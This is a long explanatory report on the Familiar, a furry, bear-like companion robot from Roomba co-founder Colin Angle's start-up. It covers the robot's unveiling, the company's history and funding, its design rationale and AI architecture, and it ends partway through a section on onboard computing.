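# Familiar, the companion robot unveiled by Roomba creator Colin Angle

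## What was unveiled, and by whom

The Familiar is a furry, four-legged companion robot, meaning that its main purpose is company or social interaction, not physical work. Its maker is Familiar Machines & Magic, a Boston-area start-up whose chief executive, Colin Angle, co-founded the robot maker iRobot. He led iRobot for decades, during which its Roomba vacuum cleaner became the first home robot that people bought in large numbers. Angle first showed the Familiar in public, as a prototype, on 4 May 2026 in New York, during an on-stage conversation at The Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything conference. He expects to sell the finished robot in 2027.

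Angle brought two Familiars to the conference. Photo captions in the Associated Press' *Roomba pioneer aims to crack the household market again* (2026) name them Winston and Daphne, although the story itself mentions only one prototype. The robots walked, responded to people and purred. A human operator controlled some of their behavior, and Angle did not disclose how much.

Robotics companies often demonstrate prototypes under operator control, meaning that a person steers some or all of the robot's actions. This does not make a demonstration dishonest, but it limits what an audience can conclude. People at the conference could see that the robot can walk and move its face and body in a lifelike way, but they could not tell which reactions came from its own software and which came from the operator. That distinction might be a detail for a robot that lifts boxes, but it is central for the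 Familiar because the company mainly intends to sell its ability to respond fittingly to a person's mood or habits.

Angle has been fairly open about how unfinished the robot was. A few weeks before the conference, he played a promotional film to Lance Ulanoff, who describes it in TechRadar's *This is the robot I wanted to build forever*. A Familiar looks around a wall into a living room where an elderly woman and her adult daughter are sitting, then walks over to them. In another scene, it pats a man with its paw. Angle told Ulanoff that the robots in the film were real and that "none of this is CGI", which rules out animation but not an operator off camera. Angle said the goal was a robot that goes beyond Disney's animatronics and is "not man in the loop, but actually autonomous". He could not yet name the AI models the robot would use because the best available model kept changing from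 month to month.

In Xconomy's *The iRobot Q&A* (2012), Angle said that software that works in a demonstration may be only a few weeks from being ready for sale, but a robot at that stage is much further away. By that standard, the New York event is good evidence that Familiar's body works, but not of much else.

The warmest published reaction to the prototype came from Maja Matarić, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who co-founded the study of robots that give social and emotional support. She told the Associated Press that when she first saw it, she got down on the ground to hug and pet it. Matarić is also one of the company's advisers, so her reaction is not independent.

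### The robot and the words for it

Reporters disagree about the Familiar's size. The Associated Press compared it to a bulldog. *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots* (Crowe, 2026) described "a small dog", while TechRadar said it was closer to a collie or a smaller golden retriever. The company's announcement does not give a height, length or weight.

The descriptions otherwise match. The robot has large dark eyes, the ears and paws of a bear cub, and a touch-sensitive plush coat, which is white and tan on the prototype. Its eyes blink, and its ears, brow and tail move. It has no screen, and it makes animal-like sounds but does not speak. Angle calls the shape an "abstract bear" and says he avoided a dog or cat so that buyers would not expect the robot to behave like one.

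Familiar's body has 23 degrees of freedom, or independent ways it can move, such as one joint turning about one axis. The robot also has cameras and microphones.

The company attributes the robot's behaviour to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Generative AI produces new output instead of picking from a fixed script, and in the Familiar that output is a choice of what to do next rather than text. Angle outlined the process in IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot Founder Wants to Put a Robotic Familiar Into Your Home* (2026). A small multimodal model, which takes in several kinds of input together, such as images, sound and text, makes a broad decision about what the robot will do. The robot carries out the decision using a behaviour tree, a branching plan that breaks a goal into smaller steps and specifies what to do when one fails. Its movement control comes from reinforcement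 learning, or training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. All of this runs on a computer inside the robot rather than on the maker's servers, which engineers call on-device AI or edge AI.

In folklore, a familiar is the animal companion of a witch or wizard, and Angle told the Associated Press that he was surprised he could trademark such an old word. In its press release, Familiar Machines & Magic (2026) uses "Familiars" for a whole class of AI systems that have a body, perceive their surroundings, develop a distinct personality and change through life with people. The bear-like robot is the "first Familiar", and here "Familiar" means that robot unless the text mentions others.

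The company also avoids the word "owner" and instead calls the person a Familiar lives and bonds with the robot's "guardian". Angle has spoken of a special link between the robot and one guardian, but BBC Science Focus' *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (2026) uses the plural for everyone who shares a home with it. It is not yet clear how the robot would divide its attention within a family.

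Angle places the project within physical AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the world through a machine's body. Most investment in physical AI goes to machines for physical work, such as the humanoid robots that several companies are developing for factories. Angle wants to build machines for what he calls "emotional work", meaning company, comfort and encouragement rather than chores. In *Roomba CEO's new home robot*, an interview for the podcast TechFirst with Koetsier, he valued this half of the field at $2.5 trillion over the next couple of decades but did not name a source for the estimate.

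### From Artificial Creatures to the Roomba

Angle presents the Familiar as a return to an old plan. He founded iRobot in 1990 with Helen Greiner, a fellow computer-science student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Rodney Brooks, a professor. He told Koetsier that the company was first called Artificial Creatures Inc. Well before he made robot vacuums, Angle worked on Genghis, a six-legged walking robot. It ran on an 8-bit processor with 256 bytes of memory, according to a profile from the CTA, the trade association behind the CES technology show.

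iRobot and the toy maker Hasbro developed My Real Baby, a doll that reached shops in 2000 and changed its facial expression to suit simulated moods. All Global News' *iRobot Co-founder Launches New Home Robot Startup, Seeking $30M* briefly mentions Grommet, a prototype home companion that iRobot built in the same period. Neither became the company's business. Angle told TechRadar that he has had something like the Familiar in mind for 30 years.

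iRobot succeeded instead with the Roomba, which didn't depend on its owners' affection. It launched in 2002 at $199 and did one job. A profile in The Boston Globe put the company's sales at more than 40 million consumer robots, and a 2026 press release from Familiar Machines & Magic put them at more than 50 million. Many people named their Roombas, but "that was hardly the point", Angle said in Business Insider's *Roomba inventor Colin Angle made robots useful* (2026).

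The press release relies heavily on the 50 million figure, which is evidence that Angle's team can manufacture and sell a robot. Few people have taken a home robot from prototype to mass production, and fewer still have done it at a price ordinary households would pay. The figure has much less bearing on whether people will grow fond of a robot, since a vacuum cleaner is worth having if it cleans the floor, whether or not anyone in the house likes it.

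iRobot's later troubles led directly to the new company. Cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, cut into its sales, and in 2022 Amazon offered to buy it for $1.7 billion. (Business Insider puts the deal at $1.4 billion, which reflects a lower price that the two companies agreed in 2023.) The Next Web's *The man who put a Roomba in every home* recounts what followed. Regulators in the United States and Europe investigated the purchase for 18 months, and Amazon abandoned it in January 2024. Angle stepped down as chief executive and chairman that month, and iRobot cut 31 per cent of its staff. In December 2025 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure under which a company restructures or sells itself under court protection, and its assets went to a Chinese manufacturer. Angle has called the bankruptcy "avoidable" and blamed the regulators.

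The Next Web suggests that the new venture's design reflects a lesson from iRobot: rivals can copy a vacuum cleaner and undercut its price, but would find it harder to copy a robot whose value lies in learned behaviour. This is plausible, but it is the outlet's interpretation, not a strategy Angle has set out. Angle also still worries about the cost of parts. One of the first things his new company made was a cheap motor unit with a built-in gearbox and position sensor, which he told TechRadar determines the scale of the entire robot. A competitor with access to similar parts and AI models might catch up faster than The Next Web's argument suggests.

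### The company and its money

Angle started Familiar Machines & Magic with two former iRobot colleagues soon after he left that company. Chris Jones, formerly iRobot's chief technology officer, runs research and development. Ira Renfrew, who also worked on Scout, a delivery robot that Amazon later dropped, leads product and personnel. The company is based in Woburn, just outside Boston, and lists offices in Boston, Los Angeles and Hong Kong.

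Explaining the name, Angle told Koetsier that a "familiar machine" combines the low cost that iRobot achieved, the lifelike motion of Boston Dynamics' robots, and Disney's animatronic characters, which are robotic figures. The "magic" is generative AI. The company has hired along the same lines, and its press release mentions people from Disney Research, Boston Dynamics, Amazon, MIT and the audio companies Bose and Sonos. Morgan Pope, the creative director, came from Disney Research. He told IEEE Spectrum that the project looked feasible because Disney's two-legged robots had learned to walk over varied ground without very precise or expensive motors, and because generative AI had become good at creating "the plausible assumption of intelligence". That phrase describes the impression the robot makes on people and leaves open how much it understands.

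The company also employed Hollywood screenwriters, whose stories about the character help train the AI model. Besides Matarić, its advisers include Marc Raibert, who founded Boston Dynamics, and Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot head Kismet at MIT and later the tabletop robot Jibo. Angle sits on the board of Boston Dynamics.

Before May 2026 the company operated in "stealth", meaning it had not shown a product, but its existence was publicly known. *Former iRobot Founders Creating AI-Powered Home Robots* (Hughes, 2024) reported in November 2024 that Angle and two other iRobot veterans had formed a start-up for health and wellness robots. At about that time, an investor told The Boston Globe that the start-up was looking into companions, possibly AI-driven "furry pets". The concept shown on stage in New York was therefore at least a year and a half old.

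The software was apparently much newer. Angle told several journalists that the robot would have been impossible six months earlier because the AI it needs did not exist. If so, the team could have had only a few months to work with some of the robot's most important components before the unveiling, which would help explain the operator and the unsettled choice of AI models.

The first public figures on the company's funding come from a Form D, a notice that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately. TechCrunch's *iRobot co-founder's new home robot startup hopes to raise $30M* (2024) reported on 16 December that the company was seeking $30 million and had raised $15 million from eight investors. The form did not name the investors, but the venture firm Data Point Capital listed the company in its portfolio.

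By May 2026 the company had raised a total of $30 million, according to Business Insider, still from undisclosed investors. Since this equals the sum sought in 2024, the company probably completed that round and has not announced another. The money has to pay for a walking robot, its AI and preparations for manufacturing. IEEE Spectrum describes Jibo, Anki and Mayfield, three start-ups that made social robots for the home in the 2010s, as very well funded, but none of them survived as a business.

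### What the company has announced and what it has not

In its press release, the company described the May event as its emergence from stealth, "not a commercial product launch", and promised details of applications, forms and timelines later. In interviews, Angle told Crowe that the first Familiar would be available in 2027, and he gave Business Insider and Koetsier the same year. That date is best understood as a target, since Angle told Xconomy in 2012 that the biggest surprise of his career was how long a robot takes to get from idea to product.

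The transcript that Koetsier published appears to contain an exact release date, but no other interview or company statement repeats it, so this report does not treat it as the release date. Near the end, Angle says, "The product launches next year—May the 4th. A little Jedi magic." He may have meant 4 May 2027. But the unveiling was also on 4 May, which *Star Wars* fans celebrate for the pun on "May the Force be with you", and the conversation was about the company coming out of stealth, so the transcript may run two remarks together.

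Angle has not disclosed a price, and says only that the cost will be similar to that of a pet. Battery life is also unknown, though he told TechRadar that the robot can manage a walk and will recharge itself when necessary. It can go outdoors, but not in the rain.

The announcement also contained no evidence about the robot's effect on the people who live with it. Such evidence would need to address two ideas from research on companion robots. The first is the novelty effect, in which people use a new device a great deal at first and then less as the novelty fades. IEEE Spectrum attributes the failure of the earlier start-ups mainly to their struggle to hold people's interest over the longer term, and a few minutes on stage cannot show whether the Familiar would do better. The narrator of the company's film promises that "over years, the relationship deepens", but the company was only about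 two years old when Angle showed the film, so the line expresses a hope rather than a finding.

The second is the randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group so that researchers can attribute any difference between the groups to the treatment. Without such a trial, it would be hard to tell whether a Familiar had made its guardians less lonely or more active, or whether the people who chose to buy one were already changing their lives. Familiar Machines & Magic promised to share research as it develops the robot but did not say what kind.

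The company's most recent substantial statements came in late August 2026, when Renfrew spoke to BBC Science Focus. The magazine gave 2027 as the expected year of sale and again compared the price to the cost of a pet without giving a figure. Renfrew said the company wants to serve the general public rather than a niche, although certain groups have shown particular interest. By early December 2026, no later announcement had been found, and the Familiar remained a prototype with no published price, order date or results from use in homes.

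## A pet-like robot that is no known animal and does not talk

The company defines a Familiar as an AI system with a body and a personality that changes as it lives with people. That definition would fit many machines. Angle and his co-founder Ira Renfrew usually narrow it by comparing the robot with things people already know and saying how it differs from each.

### What the company means by a familiar

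Angle rejects the word "toy" most firmly. Landymore's *Man Who Invented Roomba Moves Into Household Demon Market* quotes him as telling The Verge, "If this is a toy, we've failed." Success would be "a creature that you want in your world". He also told the Associated Press that he did not want a "watch-me toy", which seems to mean a device that performs while its owner looks on.

The robot also differs from a voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, which answers questions and carries out spoken requests. The Familiar hears speech but does not reply in words, and the company does not want it to obey every command. IEEE Spectrum explains that perfect obedience would break the illusion that the robot has desires of its own. The Familiar is also not a humanoid, which is a robot with a human-shaped body.

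Like a service animal, the Familiar is supposed to notice what a person is doing and step in to encourage or discourage it. But service animals are also trained to perform tasks for someone with a disability, and the company has not announced any such task for the robot.

Angle described the robot to Crowe as "something pet-like, but not bound by those expectations", and Renfrew told BBC Science Focus that it is "not a pet replacement". But Angle told the Associated Press that one target group is retired people who still enjoy pets but are reluctant to care for a new one. For those buyers, the robot would take the place of a pet. The two positions are compatible if the company means only that nobody should give up a living animal for a Familiar. Angle told Koetsier that many of the most enthusiastic early adopters already own pets.

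The founders differ more on how to judge success. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that the company will have failed if people don't pet the robot and spend time with it. Renfrew said the honest measure is whether the robot leaves people more connected to their own lives rather than "more attached to the machine", and compared the Familiar to an Apple Watch or an Oura ring, which track the wearer's health and activity. A robot whose owner spent every evening with it and stopped seeing friends would pass Angle's test but fail Renfrew's. Angle also says the robot should not replace human relationships, so he may see affection for it as a way to reach Renfrew's goal. The company would still need to measure both people's affection for the robot and their connection to the rest of their lives.

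The name also suggests loyalty. A witch's familiar does her bidding, and Angle told Crowe that he wants a "hyper-loyal" creature that looks out for its guardian. Salon's *AI-enabled pets are here. Does anyone want them?* (2026) uses the same comparison to ask whether the robot will serve its buyer or its maker. The answer depends mostly on what happens to the data the robot collects.

### The argument for an abstract bear

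Angle chose the robot's shape because of an argument about expectations, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge what a robot can do from the shape of its body.
2. The shape of a human, a dog or a cat leads them to expect things that today's robots cannot do.
3. An "abstract bear" leads them to expect little in particular.
4. People enjoy a robot that does more than they expected, and a robot that does less disappoints them.

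If all four are true, people should be happier with an abstract bear than with a robot dog of equal ability.

Angle told Koetsier that people expect a smart speaker shaped like a puck to talk and play songs, but if the same device looks human, they wonder whether it has emotions or can clean their room. He told Crowe, "If I try to make a robot dog, I disappoint," and he told TechRadar that humanoids lead people to expect far more dexterity and understanding than AI and robotics can deliver.

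There is good evidence that a robot's shape affects what people expect of it. *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (Dennler, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) reports three online surveys in the United States about 165 social robots. In the first, 382 people said what each robot looked like, and the researchers used the answers to sort the robots into human-like, animal-like and machine-like groups. Another 803 people rated their social impressions of the robots, and 805 rated what they thought the robots could do. Matarić, now an adviser to Familiar Machines & Magic, was one of the researchers, but the work predates the company.

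The table gives some of the mean ratings. Zero is neutral, and 1 is roughly "slightly agree".

| What people expected | Human-like | Animal-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Ability to perceive and interpret | 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| Warmth | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.83 |
| Discomfort | −0.31 | −0.73 | −0.57 |

People expected the least ability from animal-like robots and felt the least discomfort about them. They also suggested companionship as a task more often for these robots than for any other type. These findings favour Angle's choice over a humanoid. The differences are small, however, so an animal shape determines only a little of what buyers will expect. Body type accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in how well people expected a robot to perceive the world, and about 1 per cent of the variation in discomfort.

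The surveys also support Angle's decision to avoid a realistic dog. The more a dog-like robot resembled a real dog, the more people expected it to perceive its surroundings and express itself. The evidence about cats is weaker, since a more realistic robot cat raised only the expectation that it could move around and handle things.

It is less certain that people expect little of an abstract bear. In the same surveys, people who thought a robot could move around also tended to think it could perceive and express more. They expected taller robots to be more competent and to have greater physical and perceptual abilities of every kind. The Familiar walks on four jointed legs and is at least the size of a bulldog, so people may expect more of it than of a small tabletop robot. Respondents saw only still pictures of robots on a white background, so the surveys measured only first impressions.

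*An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro, 2019) describes how Shibata, the inventor of the robot seal Paro, distinguished familiar animals, such as pets, from unfamiliar ones that people know about but have rarely dealt with. Shibata argued that people may accept a robot version of an unfamiliar animal more easily because they do not know how the real one normally behaves. IEEE Spectrum places the Familiar in this tradition, along with Paro and the robot dinosaur Pleo.

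Bears only partly fit that description. Few people have lived with a bear, but many have owned a teddy bear or grown up with cartoon bears, and Baraka and colleagues point out that familiarity depends on culture and personal experience. People mainly expect a teddy bear to be soft and pleasant to hold, which is probably easier for a robot to achieve than fetching a ball.

*ESSbots, a Social Network that Jumps out of the Screen* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that people tend to expect interaction with animal-shaped robots to resemble interaction with pets, companion animals or therapy animals. If so, the bear shape may keep people from comparing Familiar with a dog in detail, but they may still expect it to behave like a pet.

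There are also reasons not to make the animal too strange. *Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education* (2025) reports on design workshops with children and animal-welfare educators. As in earlier work on a robot for adults with depression, participants preferred a familiar mammal-like appearance, a soft covering in natural colours, natural noises and touch sensors. The Familiar has most of these features. The findings support its plush coat and animal sounds more clearly than the decision not to model it on a known species.

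### Expectations that do not come from the body

Researchers widely accept the last step of Angle's argument, that unmet expectations disappoint people. *Warning*, a study of misleading robot designs, describes how people with little experience of robots infer a robot's abilities from its appearance. They may assume, for instance, that a humanoid can hold a conversation, and may be disappointed when they notice its limits.

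In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) set 24 people's expectations of a robot high or low, then gave each person either a Pleo or Sony's robot dog Aibo. They report that people with low expectations were less disappointed. With two robots and two levels of expectation, each group had only about six people. The experiment also changed what people believed about a robot's abilities without changing its body, so it is better evidence for describing a robot modestly than for giving it an unusual shape.

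In a second experiment, described in UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette*, Laurel Riek of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to hang a large banner with the help of a mobile robot programmed to make mistakes, such as dropping its end. People who had heard beforehand that it might malfunction recovered more quickly. Angle seems to have something similar in mind when he tells IEEE Spectrum that the company designed the Familiar "to motivate forgiveness". Riek's result suggests that a plain warning would help, whatever the robot looks like.

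The company's publicity could undo some of the benefit of the robot's shape. Angle told Crowe that he wants "above-animal-level intelligence" and told the Associated Press that the Familiar achieves something that "simply hasn't existed before". Buyers who read such statements will expect more than people who have only seen a photograph of a plush bear.

Dennler and colleagues warn in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that expectations can also be too low, so that people expect a robot to be useless. This is a risk for a robot that does no chores, because people won't pay for it unless they expect something from it. The expectations argument is about satisfaction after the purchase and helps little with the decision to buy.

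### Cute or creepy

The roboticist Masahiro Mori coined the term "uncanny valley" for the point at which a machine looks human enough to repel people but not enough to pass as human. According to Salon, it is unclear whether robot pets need to avoid the same problem. Dennler and colleagues cite one study that found a similar effect with animal-like designs, and another that found that robots were eerier when they were hard to categorize or had features unusual for their category.

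This second finding is awkward for the company, which deliberately made its robot hard to identify. The Familiar's legs may reduce the problem, since robots with more legs tended to seem less ambiguous in the surveys. People can see that it is some kind of animal, even though they may not know which one.

Commentators disagree about the Familiar. Landymore called it "a demonic mockery of an actual flesh and blood pet", although he granted that it was superficially cute. Petfood Industry's *The Familiar, an AI-powered robot pet, has zoodroid potential* calls it cute and says it avoids the uncanny valley because it does not try to look like a real animal. These are single opinions, but Dennler and colleagues found that people often split into two groups over how much they identified with a robot, more often with animal-like robots than with others. An average rating could therefore fail to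 show that many people would not want a Familiar in the house.

### Why it does not talk

Angle's main reason for leaving out speech is safety. He told IEEE Spectrum that he does not believe today's AI can talk to people "in a safe, responsible fashion". He told Business Insider that a silent robot cannot give bad advice, so parents would not need to worry about it discussing dating with a four-year-old. Landymore notes that AI-powered stuffed animals for children have already given advice on where to find pills and how to light matches, and have talked about sexual fetishes.

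A robot that only purrs cannot state a false fact or give dangerous instructions, but it can still misjudge what someone needs. The Familiar is supposed to notice when someone has been on the phone for too long and invite them to go for a walk. This amounts to advice without words, and it could be bad advice if the person is ill or is messaging a relative in trouble.

The decision may not be permanent. Angle told Koetsier that the company was not yet fully comfortable with conversational AI, and he suggested to Crowe that later Familiars might communicate in other ways once this can be done responsibly. If a later model talks, the company will need a different safety argument.

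### What it can express without words

The Familiar has to communicate through its face, body and sounds. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that people would be amazed at how much a tail, wiggling ears, blinking eyes and a movable brow can convey, and that the brow can look happy, sad, angry or annoyed. The robot can also stretch in greeting, approach or back away, and touch someone with a paw. Angle told TechRadar that people should understand within a few minutes whether it wants attention, to be picked up or to go for a walk.

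Some of these signals have a practical use. Morgan Pope, the creative director, told IEEE Spectrum that the robot can act frightened if someone carries it somewhere high or puts it near an open flame. The animal-welfare educators in the design workshops also said it was important for a robot to give signals and show dislike, because one that seems to enjoy everything would teach children little about how to treat an animal.

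Making a robot seem alive is easier than making its meaning clear. *Zoomorphic Gestures for Communicating Cobot States* (2021) tested dog-like gestures on a cobot, a robot arm that works alongside people. People rated the arm as more lifelike when it used these gestures and often compared it to a dog. They also felt somewhat less safe than with abstract gestures or lights, although their safety ratings stayed above the middle of the scale. Some people misread a blinking light meant to show urgency, thinking the robot was processing something and they should wait. A guardian could similarly misread the movement of a tail or an ear.

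An invented animal may be especially easy to misread. People who have lived with dogs know what a wagging tail usually means, but they have no such experience with an abstract bear like the Familiar. The robot partly avoids this problem by borrowing signals from dogs and cats, such as the greeting stretch and the purr, but its guardians will have to learn any unfamiliar signals from scratch. IEEE Spectrum's writer, who keeps reptiles, expected its body language to work best for dog owners, less well for cat owners and hardly at all for people like him.

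Angle's claim about the first few minutes would be easy to test. The company could show the robot to people who had never seen it and ask them to match each signal to one of, say, four meanings. Guessing would give 25 per cent correct answers, so people should score far above that if the signals are clear. A harder test would ask people what each signal meant without giving them choices. The company has not published results from either test, and the reactions at the New York event are not a substitute.

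Even if people can read the robot's expressions, it cannot explain its actions to them. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed people pictures of three home service robots and asked what explanations they would expect for the same set of actions. For each robot, most answers credited it with mental capacities, though this was more common with the more human-like ones. A guardian is therefore likely to wonder why the Familiar did something and to assume that it had a reason. If it walks away, it might have recognised that the guardian was busy, or it might need to recharge, and it cannot easily show which with its tail or brow.

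The robot also cannot ask what its guardian wants. Angle says that it learns which behaviours get a positive reaction and adjusts, and the guardian can speak to it. But someone who laughs and pats the robot when it interrupts a film may like the robot without wanting more interruptions. A talking device could ask, while the Familiar would have to infer the answer from many evenings. This matters most when it acts as a coach, because it is supposed to help people work out an ideal routine, which depends on what they value as well as what they usually do.

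### In what sense it could be alive

The company says in its press release that its mission is "to create artificial life to build a more caring world". Angle has said of the robot that "for some definition of alive, it's alive".

Taken literally, the remark is almost certainly true, because some definitions of life are very loose. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Artificial life* gives the example "It's life if it dies when you stomp on it", and notes that a steam engine or a pendulum would then count as alive. According to Shalizi, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby used to say such things in earnest. A definition that includes a pendulum would also include a Familiar, but it would include a Roomba as well.

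Artificial life is also a field of research, in which people build systems that recreate processes found in living things. Researchers do not agree on one definition of life, but two requirements come up often. One is evolution, in which living things reproduce and their offspring inherit variations that affect their own chances of reproducing. Familiars do not reproduce, and engineers decide what changes from one version to the next. The other is self-maintenance, in which a living thing continually makes and repairs its own parts. The Familiar can recharge itself, which is a small step toward self-maintenance, but it cannot mend a torn coat or replace a worn motor. Angle expects guardians to help keep it running.

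Steve Grand, who wrote the computer game *Creatures* nearly 30 years ago, describes it as a simulation of artificial life with "cute, furry animals with their own genes and biochemistry". Unlike those on-screen animals, the Familiar has a body that people can touch, but its character comes from stories by screenwriters, not from simulated biology.

Angle seems to use "alive" mainly to describe a robot that acts without waiting for a command and keeps a consistent character. He told IEEE Spectrum that the Familiar is artificial life with "its own personality and goals", and TechRadar that it is "always awake and alive even when it's recharging", which means that it stays switched on and responsive. The company can reasonably aim for this behaviour, and people could check whether it has succeeded.

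The remark gives no reason to think the robot feels anything. A Familiar cowers near a flame because Pope's team wanted a way to warn people about a hazard, and cowering can do that well whether or not the robot feels fear.

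## How it senses, decides and moves

A chain of programs, each passing its result to the next, produces the Familiar's behaviour. Angle has described the chain most fully to Koetsier and IEEE Spectrum, and the two accounts broadly agree.

The table follows one case, a guardian still on the sofa with a phone at midnight, through each stage of the chain. Angle often uses late-night scrolling as an example, but the company has not published a record of what the software does at each stage. The middle column summarizes Angle's descriptions, and the right-hand column is invented for illustration.

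| Stage | What Angle has described | The phone at midnight (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Stereo cameras, rangefinders, a touch-sensitive coat, and microphones with speech-to-text | The cameras pick up a seated person, a lit phone and a dark room. Nobody is speaking. |
| Interpretation | A small multimodal model trained on stories takes in speech and vision together | The scene resembles stories about someone who is up late and absorbed in a screen. |
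| Emotional state and memory | Both feed into the choice of goal | The robot is calm. Its memory holds a usual bedtime of 11 and a push away last night, when it used its paw. |
| Goal | The system updates a high-level goal about once a second | "Coax the guardian towards bed" replaces "rest nearby". |
| Behaviour | An engine builds the goal out into behaviour trees | Walk to the sofa and nuzzle a hand. If nothing happens, wait and try again. If the guardian pushes it away, lie down. |
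| Movement | One motion model trained by reinforcement learning drives the body | The legs, neck, ears and tail carry out each step while the robot keeps its balance. |
| Learning | The robot adapts to the reactions it gets | The guardian gets up, so a nuzzle becomes more likely next time. |

### What the sensors can pick up

A computer can work out distance from the small differences between the views of two cameras, much as the brain does with two eyes. Rangefinders measure distance directly, usually by timing a reflection of light or sound. The robot can estimate where a voice is coming from because the sound reaches each of its several microphones at a slightly different moment.

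Familiar's touch-sensing coat is less new than Angle implied when he told Business Insider that he had seen "almost zero" robots meant for human connection take advantage of touch. Paro and Aibo both respond to touch. Sensing it over most of the body would still help a robot that people are supposed to stroke, and it gives the system one of its clearest signals, since a hand pushing the robot away is much easier to interpret than a frown.

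Speech-to-text software produces a transcript that a language model can use easily, but the transcript loses the speaker's tone. "I'm fine" reads the same whether someone says it cheerfully or through tears. Crowe reports that the model interprets tone as well as facial expressions and gestures, so it must also receive some information about the sound itself. The announcement by Familiar Machines & Magic is consistent with this, because it lists audio and language as separate inputs.

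In the midnight example, the sensors are well suited to detecting that a person has been sitting still with a lit phone for an hour, but much less able to detect why. Renfrew told BBC Science Focus that a Familiar will notice if someone has been "settled and disengaged for a long time". That description also fits a person reading a novel on the phone. The guardian's face might help, but the phone may hide part of it, and the robot is looking up from roughly the height of a dog.

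In an interview with Business Insider, Angle described an easier version of the task, in which the guardian says, "Daphne, I've been doing this too long," and the robot gets up and runs to the door. The guardian has already made the judgement, so the robot only has to understand a sentence and respond to it. In the same interview, Angle imagined the robot smacking him on the leg, unprompted, after 45 minutes of scrolling. A demonstration that the robot can respond to the guardian's statement would be weak evidence that it can decide for itself when to intervene.

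Following a person around the house also depends on the sensors, and it is harder than it sounds. For *Matic's Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now*, Davis (2026) spent a few days testing new voice and gesture controls on a camera-guided vacuum cleaner that is already on sale. He thought only the follow command still needed work, because the robot easily lost him when he rounded a corner or walked past a chair. The Familiar is taller and may have better software, but it needs to follow people far more often than a vacuum cleaner, since keeping someone company in the kitchen is one of its main uses.

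### How stories become decisions

There is no large collection of recordings of a robot bear behaving well in people's homes, so the company needed other training data. It started with the screenwriters' stories, which follow intelligent creatures through a day with the person they are attached to. Angle told Business Insider that generative AI turned these into "tens of thousands of mini stories and variations", which the company used to train the model.

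The company has not published any of the stories. Presumably each one pairs a situation with a fitting response, so that the model learns what a supportive creature would do when, for example, someone comes home upset. The method is cheap and can cover situations that are rare or would be intrusive to film, such as the evening after a funeral.

It also has two likely weaknesses. The first is that variations on a story tend to keep its assumptions. A thousand versions of the midnight scene could all imply that the person ought to put the phone down, so a large set of stories may contain few different views of good behaviour. The second is that written scenes differ from real ones. A story can state that a woman is lonely, but the robot has to infer it from a camera image and a few sounds.

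Published accounts differ on which part of the system learned from the stories. Angle told Business Insider and IEEE Spectrum that it was the multimodal model. Crowe writes that the model interprets the person, and that a behaviour engine "trained on thousands of short narrative vignettes" then determines the response. The accounts may differ only in how they divide the system into components, but the difference matters for safety. Engineers could list and test everything the robot can do if they wrote the behaviour trees by hand, but that list would be harder to draw up if the engine also learned its behaviour from stories.

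Research supports the general idea that a language model can choose expressive behaviour for a robot. In *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (2024), Mahadevan and colleagues prompted a language model to turn instructions, such as acknowledging a person who walks by, into code that used a robot's existing skills. People who watched the resulting behaviours found them competent and easy to understand. The method did not require collecting training examples for each social situation.

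Newer work adds images and sound, which brings it closer to the Familiar. *Context-Aware Generation and Modulation of Expressive Motion Behavior using Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method for generating movement from a combination of inputs. In one test, the system receives a picture of a happy-looking person, a spoken greeting from someone who has not seen the robot for a long time, and a text describing what the robot knows. In another, it receives a text about the robot's internal state and the sound of a knock. The researchers used the method on three robots: Pepper, which has a human-like upper body; the four-legged Unitree Go2; and an industrial arm.

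Those inputs closely resemble what Angle calls a "tableau" of speech and vision, with an internal state added. The research suggests that a model can produce a fitting movement when someone has described the scene clearly. The Familiar's task is harder because it has to build the description itself, all day, and decide whether to act, when the right choice for most of an evening is probably to stay where it is.

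Angle also told IEEE Spectrum that nothing about the robot's behaviour is "fully deterministic". Generative models usually assign probabilities to possible outputs and then pick one partly by chance, so the same scene can lead to a nuzzle one night and a stretch the next. This should make the robot less repetitive, but it also makes it harder to test, because engineers would have to run the same scene many times to learn how often the robot responds badly.

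### Why the model has to be small

Angle told TechRadar that the robot has an Nvidia processor, which appears in the article as a "Jensen Orin". He evidently meant the Jetson Orin, a family of small computers that Nvidia makes for robots and other machines. He did not say which version, and some are several times faster than others.

The computer limits the model in two ways. First, the model has to fit into memory. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learns during training, and engineers often compress each one to 4 bits to save space, at some cost in accuracy. The company has not disclosed the size of its model, but a model with 3 billion parameters is a reasonable illustration:

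3 billion parameters × 4 bits = 12 billion bits = 1.5 billion bytes, or 1.5 GB

That would fit on any current Jetson Orin. Speed is the tighter limit. A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, an ordinary model has to read all of its parameters from memory. The memory bandwidth, or the amount of data the computer can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

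maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

The next table applies this formula to Nvidia's published bandwidth for three versions of the computer. It compares the 3-billion-parameter model with a model ten times as large, which would take up 15 GB.

| Version | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling, 3 billion parameters | Ceiling, 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano | 8 GB | 68 GB/s | 45 tokens/s | Does not fit |
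| Orin NX | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 68 tokens/s | 7 tokens/s, with almost no memory to spare |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 137 tokens/s | 14 tokens/s |

(Nvidia later added a faster mode that raises the Orin Nano to 102 GB/s.)

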